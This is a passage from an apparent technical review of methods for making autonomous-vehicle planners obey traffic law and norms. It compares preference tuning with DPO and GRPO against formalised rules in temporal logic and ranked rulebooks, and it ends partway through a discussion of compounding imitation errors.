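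That calculation relies on a fifth of the votes going the other way. If every label for a pair agrees, as always happens when a formula or a single judge supplies the label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows. How far the planner moves then depends heavily on when the engineers stop training and on any further penalties they add. Labels usually agree in driving, because hardly anyone collects many votes on each pair.

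### Comparing a planner's own attempts

Reinforcement learning takes the other route and lets the planner generate trajectories, which a reward then scores. The most common version in driving is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematical problems. Earlier methods trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect in each situation. GRPO saves this expense by comparing several attempts at the same task. The planner generates $K$ trajectories for one scene, each receives a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

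$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Trajectories with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others less. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss for trajectories as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big)$$

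where $\rho_i$ is the trajectory's current probability divided by its probability when the planner generated it. The clipping removes any benefit from making a good trajectory more than 20 per cent more probable, or a bad one more than 20 per cent less probable, before the planner generates new samples. A separate term, again weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance from the base model.

Suppose the planner makes eight plans for the stop sign. Two of them stop and score 10, and six roll over the line and score 8 under Waymo's deductions. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the advantages are +1.73 for stopping and −0.58 for rolling. If the six bad plans hit a pedestrian instead and scored 0, the mean and standard deviation would change, but the advantages would be the same. When a group contains only two outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about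 how much worse one is than the other, so training here discourages a rolled stop as strongly as a fatal collision.

If all eight plans roll over the line, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the scene. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that engineers often run GRPO with many samples per task because the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with the others. More samples help only if they differ, and Lu and colleagues found that planners trained by imitation tend to produce slight variations on one manoeuvre. They therefore made their planner generate two trajectories for each of eight intentions, such as braking, turning left or changing lane.

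### Waymo's raters as a source of reward

GRPO needs a reward for every trajectory the planner generates, but raters have scored only a few. Xu and colleagues use their rater feedback score to provide a reward for the others. They released ratings for three trajectories in each of the 479 scenes of their validation set. They draw a rectangle, called a trust region, around each rated trajectory's position at three seconds and another around its position at five seconds. When the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more, the three-second rectangle extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to either side. The five-second rectangle extends 7.2 metres ahead and behind and 1.8 metres to either side. The rectangles shrink at lower speeds, to half this size below walking pace.

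A planned position inside the rectangle receives the rated trajectory's full score $s$. Outside it, the score becomes

$$s\times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\Delta_{\mathrm{lng}}/\tau_{\mathrm{lng}},\ \Delta_{\mathrm{lat}}/\tau_{\mathrm{lat}}\right)-1}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{lat}}$ are the distances from the rated trajectory along and across its path, and $\tau_{\mathrm{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{lat}}$ are the limits of the rectangle. At twice the permitted distance, a tenth of the score remains. The planner gets the best result from the three rated trajectories at each of the two times, and the final score is the average of the two, or 4 if the average is lower.

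Ethics was not among the raters' five criteria, so an inconsiderate manoeuvre would lose points only if a rater counted it under one of them. Legality was a criterion, but the rectangles are too generous to capture much of it. If a car approaches a red light at 40 km/h, a rated trajectory that stops half a metre before the line might earn a 10. A plan that stops three metres past the line would then earn a 10 too, because it is never more than 3.5 metres ahead of the rated trajectory and so stays inside both rectangles. This margin is reasonable for judging whether a planner chose a sensible manoeuvre, but useless for judging whether it stopped legally at a line. The score also checks the plan at only two moments, which Lu and colleagues thought invited exploitation and corrected in their training.

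Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, used the score as a reward. They first trained their planner, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, by imitation on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes. They then tuned it with GRPO on the rated scenes, using eight trajectories per sample. The tuning took 12 hours on four GPUs, and the score on Waymo's test set rose from 7.91 to 7.99.

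Imitation had improved the planner far more than feedback did. The same vision-language model scored 5.59 on the validation set without the driving training and 8.12 with it. The trajectories human drivers took in those scenes scored 8.13, which left little room for feedback to improve this score. Lu and colleagues obtained a larger gain with their more varied samples, from 7.70 to 8.21 on 100 scenes held out from tuning. Since the score is a single number, neither gain shows whether the planner became more lawful or just hesitated less.

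### What preference pairs added at Waymo

A planner may improve because it has better driving to imitate or because it learns from comparisons, and *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to separate these effects. The base model was a motion forecaster, a network that predicts how road users will move. Waymo had trained it on a large internal dataset. Unlike the planners in Waymo's public challenge, it received a map and the state of the traffic lights. For each scene, it produced 12 possible trajectories for the car.

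The researchers first fine-tuned the planner to imitate the trajectory that raters had scored highest in each scene. They then applied DPO, using preference pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general vision-language model. They gave Gemini five camera views spread over four seconds, the car's speed and route, and overhead pictures of the 12 candidate trajectories. They prompted it to work through the scene, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks, and then choose one candidate. Each choice produced 11 pairs, each matching the chosen trajectory with one of the others.

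| Training | Average rater score | Average distance from the best-rated trajectory over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.08 | 3.2 m |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs only | 7.37 | 3.8 m |
| Imitation of the best-rated trajectory | 7.86 | 3.1 m |
| Imitation, then DPO on human pairs | 7.98 | 2.7 m |
| Imitation, then DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.07 | 2.9 m |

Plain fine-tuning raised the score by 0.78, and Gemini's pairs raised it by a further 0.21. Nearly four fifths of the improvement came from giving the planner better examples to copy, without any comparisons. That step relied heavily on human judgement, because raters chose the examples. Using judgement this way is simpler than training a reward model, but it works only where someone can offer a good trajectory.

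Surprisingly, Gemini's pairs did better than pairs built from human ratings. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest this is because human ratings are noisy and yield only three pairs per scene, while Gemini's choice yields 11. The experiment changed both the judge and the number of pairs, so it doesn't establish that Gemini judges driving better than people do. Other results suggest that Gemini isn't an especially good judge. The trajectories it picked from the base model's candidates scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.23 for those the base model ranked most likely. Human pairs also brought the planner closer than Gemini's pairs did to the trajectory that raters liked best.

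Gemini's instructions covered risk and the right manoeuvre but included no separate step for the law or for fairness to others. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which a pedestrian who is crossing illegally has almost reached the other side. The earlier versions hold back, while the version tuned on pairs drives on more efficiently. Many drivers would do the same, but whether they should depends on how much room and time the pedestrian still needs, and the rater score has no separate term for that.

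### Pairs without people

Shang and colleagues removed human judges altogether. The pairs in *DriveDPO* come from the NAVSIM simulator, which scores each trajectory by the formula

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

$\mathrm{NC}$ measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and $\mathrm{DAC}$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms are progress, time to collision and comfort. Because the safety terms multiply the rest, a collision can reduce the whole score to zero, however comfortable the ride. Waymo's rater totals do not prevent a comfortable ride from offsetting a collision in this way.

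The formula covers safety, a little comfort and hardly any law. It has no term for traffic lights, so running a red light on an empty road wouldn't lower a planner's score. According to Yang and colleagues, a later version of the benchmark added traffic lights, lane keeping and driving in the correct direction. Shang and colleagues used the earlier version for tuning, so a planner couldn't learn any of these from its score.

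Their most useful finding was that DPO works better when the rejected trajectory is unsafe but close to the human driver's. The planner chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories, and for each scene the researchers drew 1,024 samples from it. The preferred trajectory was the one with the best combination of safety and similarity to the human's. Rejecting the worst sample made the comparison too easy, so they instead rejected the one closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3. A planner trained only by imitation would rate such a trajectory highly even though it is unsafe. Out of 100, the planner scored 88.8 before DPO, 89.3 with the easy pairs and 90.0 with the hard ones. A similar method would probably suit legal norms, with a lawful stop paired against a stop just past the line, but someone would have to judge which trajectories are legal.

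Here too, most of the improvement came before training on the preference pairs. A version trained only to resemble human driving scored 82.5, and adding the simulator's scores to that first stage raised it to 88.8. DPO added the last 1.2 points. Because a formula produced every label, the labels did not limit how far DPO could move the planner, so the researchers added an explicit penalty on drift and kept the first stage's loss during DPO. The finished planner succeeded on 31 per cent of routes in a closed-loop simulator, where success requires arriving in time without a traffic violation.

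Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, also do without pairs and instead label single trajectories as desirable or undesirable. The labels again come from simulator scores and similarity to a recorded driver. Such methods are inexpensive and consistent, and they suit rules already written as formulas, but they help little with the custom and courtesy that led Ullrich and colleagues to propose human ratings.

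### Tuning for aggression

The clearest demonstration that feedback can change how a planner treats other people comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) set out to give a planner an "aggressive" driving style with a method they call TrajHF.

The researchers began with moments when human drivers had taken over from the automated system, and sorted them by reason, such as "too aggressive" or "too conservative". They used these cases to find similar situations in a large store of recordings, then marked the frames where the driver made the decisive move and checked a random sample by hand. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, less than a hundredth of the number of ordinary driving clips used to train the base model, which was as many as 487,812.

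For each scene, the planner generated eight trajectories, and the reward was higher the closer a trajectory came to what the aggressive driver had done. GRPO then reinforced the closest ones. Despite the paper's title, people did not score the planner's output during training. Li, Ren and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that trains the planner to keep reproducing the base model's outputs. As they reduced the term's weight from 0.1 to zero, a measure of how varied the planner's trajectories were fell from 0.36 to 0.25. The term works much like $\beta$ in the stop-sign example, and with less of it the planner produced fewer alternatives to the rewarded style.

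Finally, five professional annotators compared trajectories in 199 scenes, without knowing which planner had produced which, and judged which one better fitted the aggressive style. The planner tuned with reinforcement learning did at least as well as the base model in 75.2 per cent of comparisons, against 65.3 per cent for a version trained to imitate the aggressive clips. Both figures are inflated, because ties counted in favour of the tuned versions and the researchers had picked scenes where the base model clearly departed from the desired style. Still, the difference suggests that reinforcement learning taught the style more effectively than imitation of the same clips. On ordinary driving, the imitating version's average error rose from 1.04 to 1.23 metres, while the reinforced version's fell to 0.91.

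The annotators judged only driving style, not whether a manoeuvre was lawful, safe or considerate. The paper reports a strong NAVSIM score of 94.0, but for a planner pretrained without Li Auto's data, so that score doesn't measure the safety of the aggressive planner.

In one of the paper's examples, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The base model plans to follow behind, while the tuned planner moves into the oncoming lane to get past them. In another scene, both plan to pass, but the tuned planner does so much faster. Li, Ren and colleagues present both changes as more efficient and closer to how the aggressive human driver drives, and they are right by their own standard. Passing in the oncoming lane can be legal and safe when the markings allow it and there is enough room, but the reward had no term for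 either condition.

With clips of drivers who waited behind cyclists, the same reward would have made waiting more probable. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trains its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss, but on annotators' judgments of which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate. The equations are the same whatever question the annotators answer, so the choice of question and annotators determines which norms the planner acquires.

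## The case for writing the rules down

Tuning a planner on human judgement leaves the choice of norms to whoever recruits the annotators and words their question. Advocates of written rules reply that, for traffic law at least, legislatures have already made that choice. A traffic code is a public text that binds everyone on the road, and legislatures can amend it with effect from a set date. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) proposes that engineers treat the legal rules as requirements and prove that the car always satisfies them while driving. It argues that if they can prove this, nobody can hold the car responsible for a collision.

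Ratings offer no such proof, and a total like Waymo's doesn't show which rule a car broke. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) argues that engineers must put a traffic rule into a formal language before they can build it into a planner or check it in a test. A computer can then identify which rule a trajectory breaks, and when. Formal rules are also easier to amend. If a country increases the minimum distance for passing cyclists, engineers can change one number on the day the change takes effect. With a reward model, they would need to collect new ratings and retune the planner.

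### From a stop sign to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translate German traffic law into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at different times. They first collect everything that bears on a rule from the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate the rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers can check it, define its building blocks, such as "is in the same lane", and join these into a formula.

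Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, apply the method to junctions. At a German stop sign a driver must stop and give way. They treat giving way as a separate rule, and restate the duty to stop as a duty to stand still in front of the line for a set time before entering the junction. With their names for the building blocks simplified, the formula is

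$$G\Big(\big(\text{passing line}\wedge\text{stop sign}\wedge\neg\,\text{traffic light}\big)\Rightarrow O\big(G_{[0,\,3\,\mathrm{s}]}(\text{line ahead}\wedge\text{standing still})\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $G$ means "at every moment from now on", and with the subscript it means "throughout the next three seconds". $O$ means "at some earlier moment". The others are the standard logical signs for "and" ($\wedge$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\Rightarrow$). In words, whenever a car passes the line at a stop sign and no working traffic light controls the junction, the car must earlier have stood still for three seconds with the line less than a metre ahead. "Standing still" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second.

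A computer can apply this test to a recording or to a plan the car has not yet carried out. A car that rolls through at walking pace fails, however smoothly it drives. Maierhofer and colleagues list the three seconds and the one metre as parameters that the user sets, and neither number comes from the statute. A driver who stops completely for two seconds violates the formula, as does one who waits a metre and a half short of the line and then drives on, though few police officers would object to either. The formula has the legislature's authority only as far as a court would accept the engineers' numbers.

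Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings from two German junctions and found that about 90 per cent of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. They consider this low, because most of the vehicles never came to the stop sign and so counted as compliant. Some of the others rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it. Unlike a planner trained by imitation, a rule written as a formula doesn't pick up such habits. But the junction rules are incomplete, since they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals, and assume that the car has a clear view.

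### Vague words and exceptions

*On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) examines Dutch traffic law for features of legal texts that have long been hard to model on a computer: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vagueness, changes in the rules and the need for common sense. Vagueness is the most obvious. German drivers, for example, must generally keep far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but the regulation gives no distance in metres.

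Maierhofer and colleagues reply that traffic rules are imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records the scene around it, so it can apply a more precise rule. They calculate the safe distance as

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_p^2}{2a_p}+v\,t$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_p$ is the speed of the car ahead, $a$ and $a_p$ are the hardest braking each can manage, and $t$ is the following car's reaction time. They set $a$ to 10 m/s², $a_p$ to 10.5 m/s² and $t$ to 0.3 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the required gap is about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 32 metres. So the law's purpose and some physics determine the form of the rule, but the answer still depends heavily on a number that someone has to choose.

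The word "generally" needs different treatment. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a method that uses two versions of the distance rule, one to detect only certain compliance and the other only certain violation. A person has to judge the drives that satisfy neither. This is an honest way to handle vagueness, but it works best when clear cases are common. For a duty to drive "reasonably" or "considerately", the undecided cases might include most of the interesting ones, and the engineers would again need something like raters.

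Exceptions are easier to write down. When another car cuts in, the gap behind it may be too small through no fault of the following driver. Maierhofer and colleagues put this exception into the "if" part of the formula, so the following car does not have to keep the required distance from the other car for the first three seconds after it starts to cut in. Their rule against driving faster than traffic in the lane to the left has several exceptions, including one for passing slow queues at only a slightly higher speed. This works for every exception that someone has thought of, but finding them takes work and the number of clauses grows quickly. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) divides 25 articles of a Chinese traffic regulation into more than 90 clauses so that a computer can monitor them.

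Formal rules also make it possible to measure how often ordinary drivers break the law. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from recordings of German motorways. About 63 per cent kept a safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. The safe-distance formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which few human drivers could match, so even fewer would have passed with a realistic reaction time. If these recordings are typical, a planner that copies such drivers perfectly will break some rule on most stretches of motorway.

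### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes every available trajectory breaks at least one rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the rulebook, a method for such cases developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against hitting people could measure the energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision at least slows down as much as possible.

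The rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the ranking is a single list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break a tie.

This can lead to a different choice from adding up penalties. Suppose plan A crosses a solid line without discomfort, while plan B stays in its lane but causes 15 units of discomfort. A conventional cost function gives crossing the line a weight of 10 and each unit of discomfort a weight of 1.

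| Plan | Line crossings | Discomfort | Weighted sum | Result if the line ranks above comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 10 | Loses on the first rule |
| B | 0 | 15 | 10 × 0 + 1 × 15 = 15 | Wins on the first rule |

The weighted sum is lower for A, so the planner crosses the line. The rulebook ranks B higher regardless of comfort. Raising the weight of the line to 20 would make the sum lower for B, but the planner would still cross if staying in lane caused 25 units of discomfort. To rule this out, the weight has to exceed the greatest possible discomfort. Waymo's rater totals have the same weakness.

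Strict ranking can also produce absurd results. Under the same rulebook, a plan that causes a thousand units of discomfort ranks above one that lets a tyre touch the line. Engineers can avoid this by ignoring tiny violations, or by treating dangerously hard braking as a safety violation that outranks touching the line. Censi and colleagues also allow two rules to share a rank and combine them in a weighted sum. Trade-offs then happen only where someone has chosen to allow them, which seems an advantage over a single score, where any rule can be traded against any other.

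Ranking the rules also lets a car act when two of them conflict, which answers the objection that strict rules would make it freeze. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle and can avoid a collision only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses because the rule against collisions ranks higher. Engineers may be able to find such conflicts before a car encounters them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating traffic rules into small automata (models that move between defined states) and running them side by side to find where the rules conflict.

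Someone still has to choose the ranking, and the choice may be controversial. In one test, Censi and colleagues gave nuTonomy's planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

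The second ranking makes the car accept a faster collision to avoid being at fault, and many people would object to that. They can object because the ranking is written down, whereas a reward model might contain the same preference without anyone noticing. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, not engineers, should fix the most important priorities after public debate. Ullrich and colleagues also want public bodies to control the norms, but through ratings. The two proposals divide the work similarly, with Censi and colleagues suggesting an international rulebook to which each region adds its own rules and priorities.

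A rulebook can leave some priorities open. If it doesn't rank lane keeping against leaving room for a parked car, either choice is acceptable and the manufacturer may decide. Engineers can also learn lower-ranked settings, such as how much room to leave, from local driving data. The number of rules may be manageable. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

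### A rulebook that replans ten times a second

Applying ranked rules quickly enough to drive is harder than writing them down. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) built a controller for this at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, and describe it in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Every tenth of a second, the controller solves an optimisation problem to plan the next three seconds of driving, then carries out only the first step. It covers nine families of rules in four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency.

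A strict ranking would require several optimisations per step, one for each tier, which the researchers considered too slow. They use one optimisation with widely separated penalties instead:

$$J_{\text{slack}}=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\rho_j\sum_{k}\big(s_k^{(j)}\big)^2 $$

Here $s_k^{(j)}$ is the size of the largest violation in tier $j$ at step $k$. The weight $\rho_j$ is 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Because the violations are squared, small ones are penalised very little. In one step, braking 1 m/s² harder than the comfort limit adds a penalty of 100, while exceeding the speed limit by 0.01 m/s adds only 10. The controller may therefore speed very slightly to make braking more comfortable, even though regulation is supposed to come before comfort. Exceeding the limit by 1 m/s would add 100,000, far more than the penalty for any uncomfortable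 braking the car can do. For this reason, Hajieghrary and colleagues claim only that the penalties bias the car towards the right priorities, not that they guarantee them.

The researchers tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, most of them complex. The median optimisation took 28 milliseconds, and the slowest took 5.74 seconds without a time limit and 104 milliseconds with one. Across 16 safety and regulatory rules, the controller averaged 93.6 per cent compliance, compared with 93.7 for a replay of the recorded human drive and 91.8 and 91.5 for two simpler planners. When the researchers weighted all four tiers equally, the controller's gap to the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, so the ranking helped only slightly.

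The controller did worse on some rules than the average suggests. Its compliance was 2.9 points lower than the human's for the rule against crossing the road edge and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit. The human recording also helped the controller by supplying the route and serving as a weak guide. But the researchers can inspect the controller's failures in a way they couldn't with a learned planner. They can see from the log that the car relaxed the speed limit on 1.6 per cent of steps and its collision margin on 2.5 per cent.

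The recorded human drivers broke several encoded rules surprisingly often. They complied with the rule on sideways clearance only 55 per cent of the time, and with the rule on following distance 86 per cent of the time. Strict thresholds are a more likely cause than the scoring formula, which Hajieghrary and colleagues mainly blame. The clearance rule requires 1.25 metres from other objects, though many careful drivers pass parked cars more closely than that, and the following rule requires a gap of at least 2.5 seconds. The formula divides violations by all the steps in a drive, including those where a rule doesn't apply, which raises compliance scores and so can't explain the low ones.

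The choice of tiers raises similar doubts. The controller puts following distance in the lowest tier, under efficiency, although keeping a safe distance is a legal duty in Germany. It puts staying close to the recorded route in the regulatory tier, although no law requires that. Twelve of the 25 rules in the test, including those on stop signs and giving way at crossings, have no term in the controller. Hajieghrary and colleagues present it as a prototype, so gaps are unsurprising. Still, a list of "regulatory" rules can differ a good deal from the regulations, and finding the differences requires checking the list against the law.

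### Deriving requirements from the law by machine

The strongest practical objection to written rules may be the work of translating them into a form a planner can use, and language models could reduce that work. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to work out which Chinese rules apply in a given scene and what they require. They divided four national traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and built a catalogue of 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as a T-junction, a solid line or a work zone. Each provision has the tags that describe when it applies. The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of its tags, and the language model then lists what the car must and must not do.

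A model that had not been trained to assign the tags found 96 per cent of the correct ones, but only 19 per cent of the tags it assigned were correct. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, for instance, the model often added "junction" or "crosswalk" as well. Jian and colleagues then trained a short sequence of numbers for each tag, which the model receives along with the question. With these sequences, 76 per cent of the assigned tags were correct, and the model still found 95 per cent of the correct ones. The remaining errors matter because a provision with one wrong extra tag will fail to appear in some scenes where it applies.

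For the second stage, the researchers reduced 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and wrote the correct requirements by hand. They scored the model's lists by how much their wording overlapped with the handwritten ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The system scored 0.73 on what the car must do and 0.77 on what it must not do, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternative methods. This is a large improvement, but word overlap is a weak measure of legal accuracy. For example, "give way to vehicles from the left" and "give way to vehicles from the right" share almost every word, though they require different things.

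Jian and colleagues also turned their system into a monitor and installed it in the cars at a national competition in China. Twenty automated driving systems from leading research institutions drove on real roads, while software added simulated traffic to what they perceived. The 15 scenarios combined road markings and other vehicles' movements in ways meant to provoke violations. The monitor compared each car's path with the legal requirements for the scene, and experts confirmed its findings.

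Seventeen of the 20 systems crossed lane markings illegally. They crossed double solid yellow lines, changed lanes across solid white ones, or kept straddling a dashed line. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, or pedestrians on marked crossings. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent other road users as physical objects to avoid, but not who has priority.

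These figures give the share of systems that committed at least one violation in scenarios designed to be difficult. They don't measure how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic, or how commercial robotaxis would have performed. Jian and colleagues also don't report which systems used learned planners, so the test can't show whether learned planners are less lawful than rule-based ones. The test does show that a monitor built from legal texts can find violations that a test for collisions alone would miss.

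### What regulators require

Regulators generally require compliance with traffic law but leave the method to the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires an active system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has a similar requirement for fully automated vehicles. Neither regulation provides the rules in a form a computer could apply directly, so each manufacturer has to interpret them.

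Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats safety and legality separately. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. To travel legally, a car must have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This is more lenient than the perfect compliance that Rizaldi and Althoff want to prove, and someone must still decide what risk is acceptable. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

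California has concentrated on enforcement. Under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, police have been able since July 2026 to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car without a human driver appears to break a traffic law. Each notice concerns a specific violation, so the company can't answer it by pointing to a high average rating. But a manufacturer may use written rules, tuning or both to avoid a notice.

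### Written rules for learned planners

Written rules can also produce training data for a learned planner. Building preference pairs for legal norms requires judging which trajectories are legal, and the stop-sign formula can do this automatically. A computer could generate thousands of stops, keep those that satisfy the formula, and pair each with a similar one that fails, since close pairs worked best for Shang and colleagues. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains that temporal logic can also measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a rule, which could serve as a numerical reward. Jian and colleagues also suggest using post-training to build legal requirements into learned planners. Experiments would still need to test whether a planner tuned this way obeys the law.

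The rules can also be used to check a learned planner's proposals while the car is driving. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model suggests driving decisions, and a verification step tests them against formal rules such as the German safe-distance rule. *SanDRA* uses this separate step instead of putting the rules into the model's instructions, on the grounds that the model might interpret them ambiguously.

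In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) combine the approaches differently, adding a learned planner's trajectory to the candidates of a rule-based planner, which then scores them all. They doubt that better rules alone could handle social norms or a right of way that drivers have to negotiate. Even their rule-based planner has to relax its rules when something blocks the road, lowering the penalties for driving against the direction of traffic and for leaving the permitted driving area so that the car can get past.

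## The case that the mismatch starts in imitation training

Critics of imitation training argue that ratings and written rules come too late, because they are applied to a planner that has already learned to drive by copying humans. That copying has determined which situations the planner has practised, which inputs it relies on and which manoeuvres it can produce. If a car runs wide in a junction because its planner never learned to correct a small heading error, a low rating marks the result as bad but does not show how to steer back.

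These critics mostly study whether a car can drive competently, not whether it follows norms. Their findings are still relevant to norms, because a planner that can't follow its intended path through a turn can't reliably stay in its lane or halt at a stop line either.

### Parts trained for their own loss

Engineers who train the parts of a system separately must give each one its own loss, and a part can do well on its loss while making the whole system worse. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where one network (the model) learns to predict what will happen next and another (the policy) learns to act by practising on those predictions. Engineers usually train the model to be accurate on average. But a small error in a critical situation can make the policy act badly, while a large error in a situation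 the policy never enters does no harm.

The proposed remedy is to train both networks on a single objective. It rests on an inequality that holds whenever rewards are positive:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[R(\tau)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a course of events, $R(\tau)$ is its total reward, $p$ is its probability in reality and $q$ is its probability according to the model. The left side is the logarithm of the reward the policy actually receives. Training raises the right side by adjusting both the policy and the model, and the last term penalises the model for predicting events that rarely happen.

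Suppose a car tries to merge, and the other driver makes room half the time. A successful merge is worth 10 and a failed one 1, so the true average is 5.5. The right side is highest when the model predicts that the other driver will make room ten times in eleven. Both sides then equal $\ln 5.5\approx 1.70$, so the bound is exact, but the model is much too optimistic. If a policy averaged the predicted rewards without the correction term, its estimate would be 9.2.

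Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their objective is a lower bound on the real return for any model and any policy. Since $p$ is unknown, they estimate the correction term with a classifier that distinguishes real events from predicted ones, and the guarantee holds only if that classifier is optimal. In their simulated robot tasks, they left the correction out of the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration, so the guarantee no longer applied. That version matched a leading method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks.

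None of the experiments involved driving. The diagnosis still applies to separately trained driving modules, such as a pedestrian predictor that is accurate only on average, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a planner trained by imitation, because there is no reward to bound. Even for a planner trained on rewards, the theorem takes the reward as given. If the reward omits the law, neither network will account for it, even if the two are aligned with each other. A model that overestimates how often other drivers give way also seems a poor simulator for practising merging.

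### Errors that compound

Imitation teaches a planner what to do in situations that human drivers reached. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how badly this can go once the planner drives for itself. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision in familiar situations. In the worst case, a single mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is bad too. A mistake at decision $t$ of a drive with $T$ decisions then spoils $T-t+1$ of them, so the expected number of bad decisions is at most

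$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

The upper bound on bad decisions grows with $T^2$. At two decisions per second and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a 20-second drive has up to 0.8 bad decisions, and a one-minute drive has up to 7.3.

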